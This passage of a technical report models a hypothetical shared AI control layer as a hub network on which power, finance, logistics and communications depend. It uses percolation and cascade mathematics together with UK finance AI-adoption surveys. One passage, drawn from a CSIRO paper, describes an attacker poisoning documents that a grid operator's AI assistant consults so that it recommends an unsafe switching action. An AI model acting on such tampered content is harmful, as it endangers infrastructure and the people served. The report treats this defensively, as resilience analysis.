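# Modeling a Shared AI Control Layer as a Hub Network That Every Infrastructure Depends On

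## Networks, dependencies and the idea of a shared AI layer

A network of networks is a system whose parts are themselves networks and depend on one another to work. Infrastructure is the standard example. A power grid is a network of stations and lines, and a communications system is a network of servers and cables. The servers run on electricity from the grid, and grid operators send control signals through the servers. Since 2010, physicists and mathematicians have worked out how simplified versions of such systems break down, in some cases with exact formulas. Their results are relevant to the newer question of what could go wrong if power, finance, logistics and communications all ran with the help of the same AI systems, and those AI systems needed electricity and data connections.

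An AI control layer is a set of AI systems that runs on shared models, software or computing sites and that several infrastructures use to operate. In network terms, it would be a hub network, the central network on which all the others depend. Such a layer is hypothetical. Operators do use AI, but nobody has studied an infrastructure-wide layer of this kind, so no data exist on how one fails. The case for modelling it rests on expert judgement. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, warns that building AI into infrastructure could let a local disruption cascade across domains that previously had no connection. Network models cannot confirm that warning, but they can show what conditions such a cascade would require.

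### A single network

In mathematics, a network is a set of nodes and the links between them. Links within one network, such as power lines or data routes, are called connectivity links, and a node's degree is its number of connectivity links. The simplest model to solve is the random network of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, which has a large number of nodes and links each pair with the same small probability, chosen so that a node has k links on average. Real grids are not arranged this way, but the model allows exact answers.

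When nodes are removed at random until a fraction p survives, the remaining network breaks into pieces. If one piece still holds a sizeable share of all the nodes, it is called the giant component. In the basic models, nodes in the giant component count as working and all others count as failed, even if they are undamaged, on the assumption that a small fragment cannot function on its own.

*Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general form of a branching argument for whether a network has a giant component. In an Erdős–Rényi network with average degree k, a node reached by following a link has k other links on average. If a fraction p of nodes survives, kp of those links lead to surviving nodes. Exploring the network link by link keeps reaching more nodes if kp is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The percolation threshold, the surviving fraction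 below which no giant component remains, is therefore p_c = 1/k. An undamaged network needs an average degree above 1 to have a giant component. A high threshold means a fragile network, since a small loss is enough to break it.

The size S of the giant component, as a share of the original nodes, solves the equation S = p(1 − e^(−kS)). A node belongs to the giant component if it survived the removal and at least one of its neighbours belongs to it. When k = 4, the threshold is 0.25. The giant component then holds 65% of the original nodes after a loss of 30%, and 40% after a loss of half. As the loss approaches 75%, the giant component shrinks smoothly to nothing, which physicists call a continuous or second-order transition.

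### Two networks that need each other

A dependency link means that a node in one network stops working if a given node in another network stops. The link carries no traffic. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) uses such links to join two random networks of equal size, A and B. Each node in A depends on one node in B, which depends only on that same A node, a pairing rule known as the no-feedback condition. The paper's example is the 2003 Italian blackout, with power stations in one network and the control system's servers in the other.

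The cascade then runs as follows.

1. Remove a random fraction 1 − p of the nodes in A.
2. Discard every node in A that has lost its connection to A's giant component.
3. Remove the partners in B of everything A has lost, and discard every node in B that this leaves outside B's giant component.
4. Pass B's losses back to A in the same way, and continue until a round removes nothing.

The damage keeps spreading because the two networks are wired differently. Nodes that are close together in A have partners scattered across B, so a loss that A could withstand creates new gaps in B.

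In the preprint of the same paper, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) derived a recursion for the share of nodes left after each stage. For two networks with k = 4, it gives the percentages below. Odd stages remove nodes from A, and even stages remove nodes from B.

| Stage | After a 30% loss | After a 40% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Initial removal | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 64.7 | 52.7 |
| 2 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
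| 3 | 56.7 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 56.1 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 55.9 | 34.3 |
| 8 | 55.8 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 55.8 | 22.1 |
| 14 | 55.8 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 55.8 | 0 |

After an initial loss of 30%, the pair loses another 14 percentage points before it settles. A loss of 40% destroys it, although a single network with the same number of links would have kept more than half its nodes working. The decline is uneven. Around the eighth stage, the system loses only about 1.4 points per stage and could appear stable, but losses then accelerate and the last 11% fail in one step. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, suggest intervening during this slow stretch, when modest resources might halt the cascade.

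For two fully dependent networks the threshold is p_c = 2.4554/k, against 1/k for one. With k = 4 that is 0.614, so a random loss of 39% is fatal where a single network would withstand almost 75%. Setting p to 1 yields the paper's best-known figure: even undamaged, two such networks need an average degree of about 2.455 to survive at all. (The abstract of the 2009 preprint prints 2.445. That is a misprint, since the derivation in the body and the published paper both have 2.4554.)

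The pair also collapses abruptly, in a first-order transition. A node survives only if it is connected to the giant component in both networks, so the equation for the surviving share gains a square: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))². At the threshold, the working part still holds 1.2564/k of the nodes, or 31% when k = 4. Just below the threshold, it holds none. The review *Multilayer network science* (2025) classes the collapse as hybrid because the jump comes with some of the critical behavior of continuous transitions.

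The result is mathematically settled. Buldyrev and colleagues gave a physicists' derivation and checked it against simulations. Jerrum and Makai (2019), in *The Size of the Giant Joint Component*, call that argument heuristic, credit the mathematician Michael Molloy with a rigorous proof for two networks of equal average degree, and prove the case of unequal degrees themselves. The derivation and the proofs both give a critical degree of 2.4554, with about 51% of the nodes in the joint component just above it.

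How far it applies to real infrastructure is less certain, partly because many real networks have hubs, nodes with far more links than average. Hubs make a single network more resistant to random damage, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make coupled pairs more vulnerable. At the same average degree, a broader spread of degrees raises the threshold, because a hub in one network may depend on a node with few links in the other.

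A deeper problem is the rule that only the giant component works. Valdez and colleagues, including Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, warn against applying the model directly to a power grid and its control system. A grid can deliver power without staying connected as a whole, and operators can deliberately split it into islands to stop a cascade. If the model lets sufficiently small fragments keep working, the collapse tends to become continuous again. By inference, the same doubt applies to AI, since a data center cut off from most others might still serve the customers it can reach. *Modeling interdependent networks as random graphs* (2014) notes that similar techniques have led some researchers to conclude that interdependence makes systems radically more vulnerable to cascades, and others to conclude that it can protect against them.

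### Partial dependence, one-way dependence and spare supports

Full dependence is an extreme assumption. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) points out that some servers have emergency power and keep running when the local power station goes down. The coupling strength q is the share of one network's nodes that depend on the other network. For networks A and B, *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) uses q_A for the share of A's nodes that depend on B and q_B for the share of B's nodes that depend on A.

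Strongly coupled networks collapse abruptly and weakly coupled ones continuously, although both kinds of collapse proceed by a cascade. In simulations with an average degree of 2.5, coupling strengths of q_A = 0.7 and q_B = 0.6 led to an abrupt collapse, while q_A = 0.2 and q_B = 0.75 led to a continuous one. The threshold between the two can be low. If all of B depends on A and both networks have the same, fairly high average degree, the collapse of B becomes abrupt once about 21% of A depends on B.

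Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, describe an interdependency as two one-way dependencies, each of which needs its own analysis. Their example of a single dependency is a substation that supplies electricity to a water utility's pump station. If the substation needs nothing from the pump station, damage can spread from the substation to the pump station but does not come back. In the table above, if B depended on A but A did not depend on B, the process would end at stage 2. After the 40% loss, 53% of A and 43% of B would still be working, whereas two-way dependence leaves nothing working.

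Coupled networks also withstand more damage when nodes have spare supports. In *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations*, Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) let a node depend on several nodes in the other network and work as long as one of them does. With an average degree of 4 in both networks, an average of four randomly assigned supports per node, and initial damage confined to A, their equations give a threshold near 0.43, compared with 0.61 for a single partner and 0.25 for no dependence. The threshold improves even though a few nodes are assigned no support and fail from the outset. As the number of supports grows without limit, each network behaves as if it stood alone.

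### The five-network case

The model has five networks: an AI control layer in the center, and power, finance, logistics and communications around it. By assumption, all four outer networks depend on the AI layer to some degree. The AI layer in turn needs power and communications. Over longer periods it also needs finance and logistics, because a data center can compute for a while without them but eventually has to pay suppliers and replace broken hardware.

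Modellers choose what a node represents. In a power network, it could be a generating station or a substation. In a communications network, it could be a server or, as in *SPARC* (2026), a building that houses networking equipment and draws power from the grid. *SPARC*, which studies Europe, is by its own account the first to map the dependence between grid and Internet from substations to the exchange points where networks swap traffic, so such measurement is new even for two networks that already exist.

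In finance, a node could be a bank. Havlin and colleagues describe banks as a network interdependent with networks of insurers and of firms. *Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks with Dynamical Dependency Groups* gives an example in which companies are nodes and trade between them forms the connectivity links. Companies in the same industrial chain form a group in which one failure causes the rest to fail. The same model applies to logistics, where a node might be a port, a warehouse or a depot.

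The obvious node in the AI layer is a data center. *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) models one as a facility that turns electrical power into computing power, which makes its dependency link to the grid concrete. A node could also be a deployed AI model or a software service that many operators use, but then its connectivity links and the giant component are much harder to define.

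The choice also affects which kind of failure the model can capture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes propagation from common-mode failure. In propagation, disruption in one service contributes to failure in another, as in the cascade above. In a common-mode failure, many components fail at once because they share a fault, and no component's failure has to cause another's. For example, several infrastructure operators could use the same compromised general-purpose model, a case that *SoK* (2026) raises.

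*Robustness of a Network of Networks* (2010) extends the two-network equation for propagation to n fully dependent random networks of equal average degree k, giving P = p(1 − e^(−kP))ⁿ. Each added network adds another giant component to which a node's partner must belong. Five networks need an average degree of at least about 3.82 to function together even before any nodes fail. At k = 4 the threshold is 0.956, so a random loss of some 4.4% of the nodes would bring down all five. That figure rests on the severe assumptions that dependence runs both ways and that every node stops the moment a partner stops, with no battery, second supplier or manual fallback. At the opposite extreme, with no dependencies between the networks, each could lose almost three quarters of its nodes before its giant component disappeared.

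## Surveys and official documents: how infrastructures depend on AI

The five-network case assumes that every node stops as soon as one of its partners stops. Real operators use AI for tasks ranging from drafting emails to running equipment, and many of those uses could end without interrupting any service. A realistic model therefore has to account for what kind of dependence each use creates and how common each kind is. Engineers have had terms for kinds of dependence since 2001. Figures on how common each kind is for AI are much harder to find, and the detailed ones below come from finance, where regulators asked more about adoption than about dependence.

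### Four classes of dependence

Studies of infrastructure interdependence usually start from a classification by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. They cited the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite as proof that interdependence was more than a theoretical subject. Penn State World Campus reprints their definitions for a course on health care infrastructure.

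- Physical dependence is a need for another infrastructure's material output. A railway and a coal-fired power plant each supply something the other needs to run.
- Cyber dependence is a need for information that arrives through the information infrastructure. Computerized systems already controlled power grids and managed the flow of railcars when the three engineers wrote.
- Geographic dependence comes from sharing a location. If a power line and a fiber-optic cable hang under the same bridge, one explosion can cut both, although neither affects the other in normal operation.
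- Logical dependence covers every other mechanism, including human decisions. When gasoline is cheap, more vacationers drive and the highways fill up.

The classes can overlap. An AI control layer would depend physically on the power grid for electricity, while the grid would have a cyber dependence on the AI layer's forecasts or commands. Data centers on the same flood plain would be geographically dependent. A logical dependence could arise in finance if several banks' AI systems, with no direct connection between them, reacted to a falling price by selling the same asset.

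Shared AI models are harder to place in the 2001 scheme. If two operators send requests to the same AI service, each has a cyber dependence on it, which a network model represents as a dependency link to the hub. If they instead run separate copies of the same model on their own computers, they share no service, and an outage at one doesn't affect the other. But a flaw in the model can still disable both. The scheme's closest match for this common-mode failure is the bridge example. Dependency links cannot represent such a failure, so a modeler has to remove both nodes together at the outset.

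The 2001 definitions are also looser than the one in the network models. Rinaldi and colleagues define a dependency as a connection through which the state of one infrastructure "influences or is reliant upon" the state of another (quoted in Petit and Lewis, 2015, *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies*). A grid that runs slightly less efficiently without AI forecasts depends on AI by that definition, but not in a network model, because the grid keeps running. Counting every influence as a dependency link would make the coupling strength q too high and make the system look more fragile than it is.

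### What the models need to know about an AI system

The most important fact about an AI system is what its users lose when it stops. If it gives advice, people have to decide without it. If it optimizes, for example by finding cheaper delivery routes, the operator can usually continue at a higher cost. If it supervises, watching for faults or fraud, the service can keep running with less warning of trouble, unless safety rules forbid running it unmonitored. In closed-loop control, the AI reads measurements and acts on equipment or accounts without waiting for a person, so the process may stop when the AI does. Closed-loop control is therefore the most likely of these uses to create a dependency link.

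Even then, a substitute such as a second supplier, an older control program or trained staff can keep the node working. In the models, each substitute counts as an additional support only if it can fail independently of the first. Two AI suppliers that rent computers from the same cloud company may therefore count as one support. Staff may not count at all if they have never practiced running the process by hand. *SoK*, a paper by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, makes a similar point that operators must design, exercise and maintain human control, rather than assume they have it because they can nominally override the machine.

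The substitute also has to take over before harm follows. The grace period in the models is the time available for this. The CSIRO researchers propose a related measure, the time from the start of unsafe AI behavior to its containment, a safe fallback or a handover of authority. This time includes noticing the problem, checking that the alarm is real, deciding what to do and confirming that the action worked. If a plant could run for 10 minutes without its AI and the handover to manual operation took 15, manual operation would start 5 minutes too late.

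The direction of dependence also matters. A data center probably does not depend on a hospital that uses its AI, but it does depend on its power company. Sometimes the dependence is mutual only during recovery. If engineers need the AI to restart the grid and the AI needs grid power to restart, neither can restart without an outside source of power or control. The basic cascade models do not include repair, so they cannot represent this problem.

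| Question about the AI system | Possible answers | What it sets in a model |
|---|---|---|
| What do users lose when it stops? | Advice, optimization, supervision or closed-loop control | Whether a dependency link exists; summed over all nodes, q |
| Is there a substitute? | None, manual operation, an older program, a second supplier | Number of supports per node |
| How soon does harm follow? | From fractions of a second to months | Grace period |
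| Does the AI depend on this user? | No, yes, or only over long periods | Direction of dependence |
| Does restoration need the AI? | No or yes | Direction during recovery, in a model that includes repair |

These distinctions can change the numbers a lot. A hypothetical power company has 200 substations and uses AI to plan maintenance at 120 of them. At 20 of those, AI also controls equipment directly. Twelve of the 20 have a conventional controller that takes over in time, but the other eight would stop if the AI failed. The company could truthfully report that 60% of its substations use AI, but q, counted as the share with no working substitute, would be 4%.

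An AI system can also do damage while it is working. *SoK* describes a hypothetical company that runs transmission lines and uses an outside supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. An attacker tampers with documents that the assistant consults, and it recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator, short of time and facing a large number of alarms, accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which slows the recovery. The company's q would be zero because it could keep transmitting power with the assistant switched off, yet the assistant has contributed to a failure. If several companies used the same assistant and the same documents, they could all receive the bad advice at once.

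### Finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, came out on October 26. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives the results of the previous round. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded to the new survey, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of those, 105 completed the full version, which covered AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions) in detail.

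Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Fewer firms used agents with greater authority. Agents provided decision support at 80% of firms and carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%. At 22%, agents had conditional autonomy, with human approval required for certain actions. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which could start and carry out actions "with limited real-time human involvement". These categories overlap because one firm can run several agents.

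Few firms used agents for the tasks closest to finance's role as an infrastructure. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Automated customer communications were more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned deployments. If a bank's chatbot fails, its customers are worse off, but the bank can still settle payments.

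Autonomy is an imperfect guide to dependence, though. A fraud filter that only approves or blocks payments under fixed rules has little autonomy, but if every payment must pass through it, payments stop if it fails. An agent with wide freedom to research investments might be easy to do without. The 46% figure for firms whose agents act within rules therefore doesn't show how many of those firms depend critically on them.

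The 2% also represents only about two of the 105 firms. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 7%. The percentages give every firm equal weight, so a firm that clears payments for half the country counts the same as a small insurer. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the participating firms rather than a comprehensive assessment.

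The survey's figures, compared with those from earlier rounds, suggest that firms are using more technology from outside suppliers, especially in the systems they consider important.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems implemented by third parties | – | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems implemented by third parties | – | 35% | 53% |
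| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | – | 73% | 79% |

The regulators warned that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons between years. The 2026 cloud figure, for example, is a share of reported cloud and computing relationships. The third row still stands out because firms relied on third parties for their most important AI systems about as often as for the rest in 2024, but considerably more often by 2026. Firms themselves rate which of their systems are "highly material". This rating is a closer measure of dependence than adoption is, but a system can be important to a firm's profits without being necessary to keep the firm running.

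Concentration among suppliers would make an AI layer resemble a hub. If the three largest cloud companies had equal shares, each would account for about 26% of the reported relationships, so trouble at one could affect about a quarter of them. The effect could be smaller, because a cloud company runs many data centers and a fault may affect only one. The figures also do not show whether a firm with two suppliers could move its work from one to the other. If both suppliers serve the same task, one may be able to cover for the other, but if they serve different tasks, the firm depends on both and the failure of either can cause harm.

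In the 2024 survey, the supply of AI models was less concentrated than the supply of cloud services. The three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. But different model suppliers may rent from the same clouds, and a bank may not know this. In the 2026 survey, 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into external AI systems as a major constraint on using them, and 40% cited information security and operational resilience.

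Regulators and firms have begun to examine those hidden layers. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a February meeting, record that members identified dependencies in the AI supply chain as a possible source of correlated risk. One of the group's workshops was examining how to make that chain more transparent, including its hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies use to build products).

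The UK also has a Critical Third Parties regime for supervising key suppliers to the financial system. According to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the finance ministry in April for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of the year. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said the regime's powers were "sitting unused". Supervising suppliers could fill a gap in surveys of banks, because cloud companies know which of their customers share a data center and the customers generally don't.

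*An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarizes a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only around 21% were past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks most of that 21% are financial technology companies. The UK figure for deployment is almost four times as high. British firms may be ahead, or their regulators may have used a broader definition that counted simpler tools as deployed agents. The samples also differ, so the gap is weak evidence about whether UK banks would struggle more without AI than banks elsewhere.

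*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF, 2026) draws on responses from 628 institutions, vendors and authorities in 151 jurisdictions. It describes AI as fast becoming "a central, structural component" of global finance. This description reflects how widely AI has spread and how much firms value it, but does not establish that finance would stop without it. The report also covers regulators' own use of AI, from which one can infer that a supervisor using the same models as the banks could lose part of its view of the system just when the banks ran into trouble.

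### Power, communications, logistics and industrial control

The British percentages should not be applied to control rooms, telephone networks or freight depots, which use different technology under different rules. *SoK* describes AI as increasingly used to operate energy, water, communications and transport systems, but the CSIRO researchers caution that public evidence is uneven across sectors. They found that industry, standards and policy papers document many practical constraints on operators better than reproducible experiments do.

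The CSIRO researchers cite *eGridGPT*, a 2024 technical report by Choi and colleagues on trustworthy AI in power grid control rooms. Such research shows that engineers take the idea of an assistant for grid operators seriously, but not how many control rooms use one or whether any need one to operate. An assistant that explains procedures and suggests actions would count as advice in the classification above. Losing it would matter most in an emergency, when operators have the least time to look things up.

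For industrial control more generally, several governments issued joint guidance in 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The CSIRO researchers cite the guidance to argue that operators need safe fallback mechanisms and clear authority to make decisions during an incident. If operators followed that advice, their AI systems would have additional supports and q would be lower than the number of installations suggests, but compliance has to be measured separately. The researchers also say that existing frameworks offer limited help with old equipment, nonstop operation, suppliers who control the model, and processes in which timing is critical to safety.

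Those constraints have mixed effects on dependence. Equipment that must run continuously and tolerates few false alarms is poorly suited to experimental AI, which should slow the spread of closed-loop control. But the same constraints also make fallbacks hard to test. An operator that cannot take a plant offline to practice manual control may have a fallback plan without knowing how reliable it is.

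In communications and logistics, automation can also be mistaken for AI. Software that reroutes data around a broken cable or assigns railcars to trains may follow fixed rules that engineers wrote decades ago. Rinaldi and colleagues already counted railcar management as a cyber dependency in 2001. A telecoms company's report that its network is highly automated therefore doesn't show how much of the automation uses AI, or whether the AI parts share a supplier. To set q for communications, a modeler would need the share of network sites that stop carrying traffic when the AI stops. For logistics, the modeler might need the share of depots that can no longer dispatch goods.

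General business surveys are much larger but do not settle such questions. The UK government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) used 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses, conducted between January 7 and April 21, 2026, followed by 50 in-depth interviews. Its subjects include how often businesses use AI, how important they consider it and how much human oversight they apply. Only one of the seven case studies is of a transport operator, a mid-sized coach company; the others include a hotel and a play charity. A sample that represents British business as a whole suits a study of the economy, but infrastructure depends heavily on a small number of unusual companies, such as the grid operator.

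### How shared models could connect the sectors

The CSIRO researchers give the fullest account among these works of how problems in AI could spread from one infrastructure to another. They describe four mechanisms, which correspond to different parts of a network model.

In a conventional cascade, AI adds a new route for damage. For example, someone corrupts a forecast of electricity demand, the grid operator schedules the wrong amount of generation, protective relays disconnect overloaded equipment, and other systems lose power. Each step causes the next, so dependency links describe this kind of cascade reasonably well.

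AI could also speed up a cascade. The researchers say physical failures spread over hours, leaving operators time to respond, while AI-mediated failures could spread at the speed of automation. In the models, this would mean a shorter grace period. The contrast is overstated for electricity, where protective relays already disconnect lines within a fraction of a second without AI. It is more persuasive for decisions that used to require a person, such as rescheduling deliveries or changing a generation plan.

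Protective AI could make matters worse. Two systems guarding neighboring equipment might respond to each other's actions and amplify a disturbance that either one alone would have damped. The basic network models leave this out because their nodes either work or fail, and a working node never makes a disturbance worse.

The mechanism most specific to an AI control layer is the compromise of a model or supply chain that several operators share. The researchers call this propagation, but in this report's terms it is a common-mode failure, which needs a different remedy from a cascade. Cutting connections between the power company and the telephone company would slow a cascade between them, but would not fix a faulty model update that both had already installed. Using different models would reduce the risk from a faulty update, but the telephone company would still be exposed to a power outage.

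Evidence for all four mechanisms is thin. The researchers screened 250 records, mainly from January 2015 to January 2026, and retained 226. They linked 157 of these to new capabilities for attack and defense but only 23 to cross-system propagation. The counts overlap, and they measure how much has been written about each mechanism, not how often it has occurred. The researchers call the evidence on propagation sparse and say this is because AI-mediated cascades across sectors are difficult to observe. Their account is best read as a list of plausible routes, some of which combine well-documented parts, such as relay cascades, with an AI failure that nobody has yet observed in that role.

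### From adoption to coupling strength

None of these figures measures q. The UK finance figures of 80% (firms with agents), 46% (firms whose agents execute actions) and 2% (firms with broadly autonomous agents) count firms that have a certain kind of system, whereas q is the share of nodes that would stop without it. Using any of the three as q would be wrong, and the choice among them could decide whether a two-way model collapses abruptly or continuously.

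A survey could measure dependence more closely by asking about services instead of technology. Operators would report whether each essential service would stop if a named AI system became unavailable, how soon it would stop, what would replace the system and when staff last tested the replacement. The answers would supply q, the grace period and the number of supports. A result such as "12% of payment services would stop within an hour" would be much more useful to a modeler than a figure for AI use.

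Operators could still give misleading answers unintentionally. A bank and a power company might both list the same substitute AI supplier without knowing that it rents space in the same data center as the supplier it would replace. The CSIRO researchers recommend inventories of AI components and their origins to expose such overlaps, but report that the tools for compiling these inventories are immature. Until the inventories exist, a survey of operators alone will tend to overestimate the number of independent supports.

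## Theory: one central network that supports all the others

If the coupling strength q hasn't been measured, a modeler can only work out what would happen at each possible value. Full dependence, q = 1, is the easiest case to solve. Partly dependent networks are more robust, so this case shows how fragile such a system could be, as long as its dependencies form no loops.

### The formula for n networks

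Jianxi Gao, Sergey Buldyrev, Shlomo Havlin and Eugene Stanley solved this case in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*. When the initial damage strikes only one of n random networks with average degree k, here the AI layer, the share P of nodes still working in each network at the end solves

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))ⁿ

A single data center shows where the exponent n comes from. Its partners are a substation, a bank, a depot and an Internet exchange, and either all five work or none does. For them to work, the data center must survive the initial damage, which it does with probability p. Each of the five also needs at least one working neighbor in its own network. In a random network, a node has no working neighbor with probability e^(−kP), so each of the five has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−kP). The networks are wired independently, so these five probabilities multiply.

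Gao and his co-authors derive the formula formally by induction. They assume that it holds for n − 1 networks, attach one more, and follow the damage back and forth between the existing networks and the new one until it stops spreading. The new network contributes exactly one more factor to the formula. Their simulations agree closely with the result.

A single round of the cascade shows why extra networks do so much harm. Suppose that k = 5 and 25% of the AI layer fails. Another 2% of its nodes lose their connection to the giant component, which leaves 73% working. Each outer network loses the partners of the failed nodes, plus a few nodes that this cuts off, and falls to 71%. The nodes cut off in the power network have different partners in the AI layer from those cut off in finance or logistics, so the AI layer takes four separate sets of losses and drops to 64%. With only one outer network,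 it would have dropped to 71%. Failures then keep spreading back and forth between the AI layer and the outer networks until nothing works in any of the five.

### Where the threshold comes from

Solving for p, the initial survival rate needed to sustain a working share P, gives p = P/(1 − e^(−kP))ⁿ. For five networks with k = 5, keeping 70% of the nodes working requires 82% of the AI layer to survive the initial damage, and keeping 53% working requires 76%. The required survival rate rises again for smaller working shares. Keeping 40% working requires 83%, and keeping 10% working would require ten times as many nodes as exist. A small remnant can't sustain itself because too few of its nodes have working neighbors in all five networks.

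The lowest value of p on this curve is the threshold. To find it, write f for e^(−kP), the chance that a node has no working neighbor, and set the derivative of p to zero. The result is a pair of equations:

f = exp[(f − 1)/(nf)]

p_c = 1/[nkf(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹]

For n = 5, the first equation gives f = 0.070, so each node in a group of five has a 93% chance of a working neighbor, and all five do with probability 0.93⁵, or about 0.70. With k = 5, the second equation gives p_c = 0.764. Multiplying 0.764 by 0.70 gives a working share of 53% at the threshold. If 23% of the AI layer fails, 58% of every network still works at the end, but if 24% fails, every network fails completely.

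A single network has no such low point. The survival rate it needs falls steadily toward 1/k as the working share shrinks to zero, so its collapse is continuous. For two or more networks, the collapse is always abrupt. The table's results are for k = 5, except the last column, which applies to any k.

| Networks (n) | Threshold p_c | Fatal loss in the damaged network | Share working at the threshold | Minimum degree |
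|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 80% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 51% | 25% | 2.46 |
| 3 | 0.618 | 38% | 38% | 3.09 |
| 4 | 0.702 | 30% | 47% | 3.51 |
| 5 | 0.764 | 24% | 53% | 3.82 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 5% | 72% | 4.75 |

The minimum degree is the average number of links per node at which p_c reaches 1, so that the networks cannot survive even the smallest damage. It rises slowly as networks are added, and a hundred of them would need an average degree of only about 7.6. Because p_c equals the minimum degree divided by the actual average degree, k, extra links lower the threshold. Five networks with k = 4 collapse after a loss of 4.4%, but with k = 5 they can withstand a loss more than five times as large.

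Giving the AI layer many more data links than the other networks have would give the whole system only modest protection. *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2011) shows that a network with far more links than the rest stops adding to the damage, so the system behaves as if it had one fewer network. In a five-network system with k = 5 in the four outer networks, even a perfectly connected AI layer would raise the fatal loss only from 24% to 30%, because those networks would still break up and take data centers down with them.

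### Star, line and tree

The formula has no term for the central network. Under full dependence, five networks have the same threshold and final working share whether they form a star with the AI layer in the middle, a branching tree, or a line in which AI depends on power, power on communications, and so on. Damage to 24% of the depots would be as fatal as damage to 24% of the data centers.

This happens because full dependence passes along a chain without weakening. If a data center needs a substation and the substation needs an exchange, the data center needs the exchange too. In any arrangement without loops, each node has exactly one partner in every other network, linked directly or through several steps. So in a star, as in a line, each group of five fails when any of its members fails. The result is surprising because a hub that supports four other networks looks like the worst place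 for a failure.

The shape does affect how the cascade unfolds. Damage to the center of a star reaches all the outer networks in the first step, while damage to one end of a line of five networks takes four steps to reach the other end. Gao and colleagues simulated stars, lines and trees of five networks with 100,000 nodes each, k = 5 and an initial loss of 15%. The damage spread differently in each arrangement but left the same share of nodes working, which the formula puts at 76%. How the damage spreads would matter to operators who could intervene partway through, but the basic model doesn't include them.

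The result also requires all the nodes in a network to depend on the same set of other networks, a condition that real AI systems could easily violate. One data center might need a bank and a substation, while another needed a depot and an exchange. In *Multiple percolation transitions in a configuration model of network of networks*, Bianconi and Dorogovtsev (2014) let the set vary from node to node, although all the nodes in a network have the same number of dependencies. The networks then no longer collapse together. As damage grows, those whose nodes have the most dependencies fail first. By that logic, an AI layer that depended on many other networks would fail before an infrastructure that depended on few. However, the solution assumes an infinite number of networks, so it doesn't give a threshold for a system of five.

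### Nodes with a single link

A network's average degree doesn't show how many of its nodes are poorly connected. In a random network with k = 5, about 4% of the nodes have one link or none. This is a minor weakness in a standalone network, but with five networks, 19% of the groups of partners contain at least one such node. A well-connected data center could fail because its partner is a substation at the end of a single power line.

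To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues replaced the random networks with random regular ones, in which every node has exactly k links but the wiring is otherwise random. For n = 5 and k = 5, the threshold falls from 0.764 to 0.605, so the fatal loss rises from 24% to almost 40%. The collapse is still abrupt, and about half of each network is working just before it. The difference is larger at k = 4, where their equations give a threshold of 0.71, compared with 0.956 for ordinary random networks. Much of the extreme fragility of five networks at k = 4 therefore comes from poorly connected nodes, not from dependence alone.

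*Networks formed from interdependent networks*, a review by Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011), extends the point to any distribution of links. If every node has at least two links and the average is above two, the system does not collapse at the first failure, even if the average is only slightly above two. If even a small share of nodes have one link or none, adding enough fully dependent networks will destroy the system, however high the average. For an AI layer, this suggests that giving an isolated site a second connection could help more than giving a busy site a tenth. The same would apply to the sites in other networks that data centers depend on.

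### Partial coupling

The position of the AI layer starts to matter once some nodes can work without their partners. If q = 0.5, each dependency exists with probability one half. When a node at the center of a five-network star fails, it takes down 2 of its 4 possible partners on average. A node at the end of a line takes down the next node half the time, the one after that a quarter of the time and so on, for an average of 0.94 nodes. At q = 1 both averages are 4. When coupling is partial, a failure is less likely to reach networks further along a chain, so the network with the most direct dependencies is the most exposed. The abstract of the published version of *Robustness of a Network of Networks* notes the same contrast between a fully dependent system and a partly dependent star.

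Shekhtman, Berezin and colleagues (2014), in *Robustness of a Network Formed of Spatially Embedded Networks*, give two equations for a star in which only the center suffers initial damage. Index 1 refers to the center and index 2 to any one of the outer networks, which are all alike:

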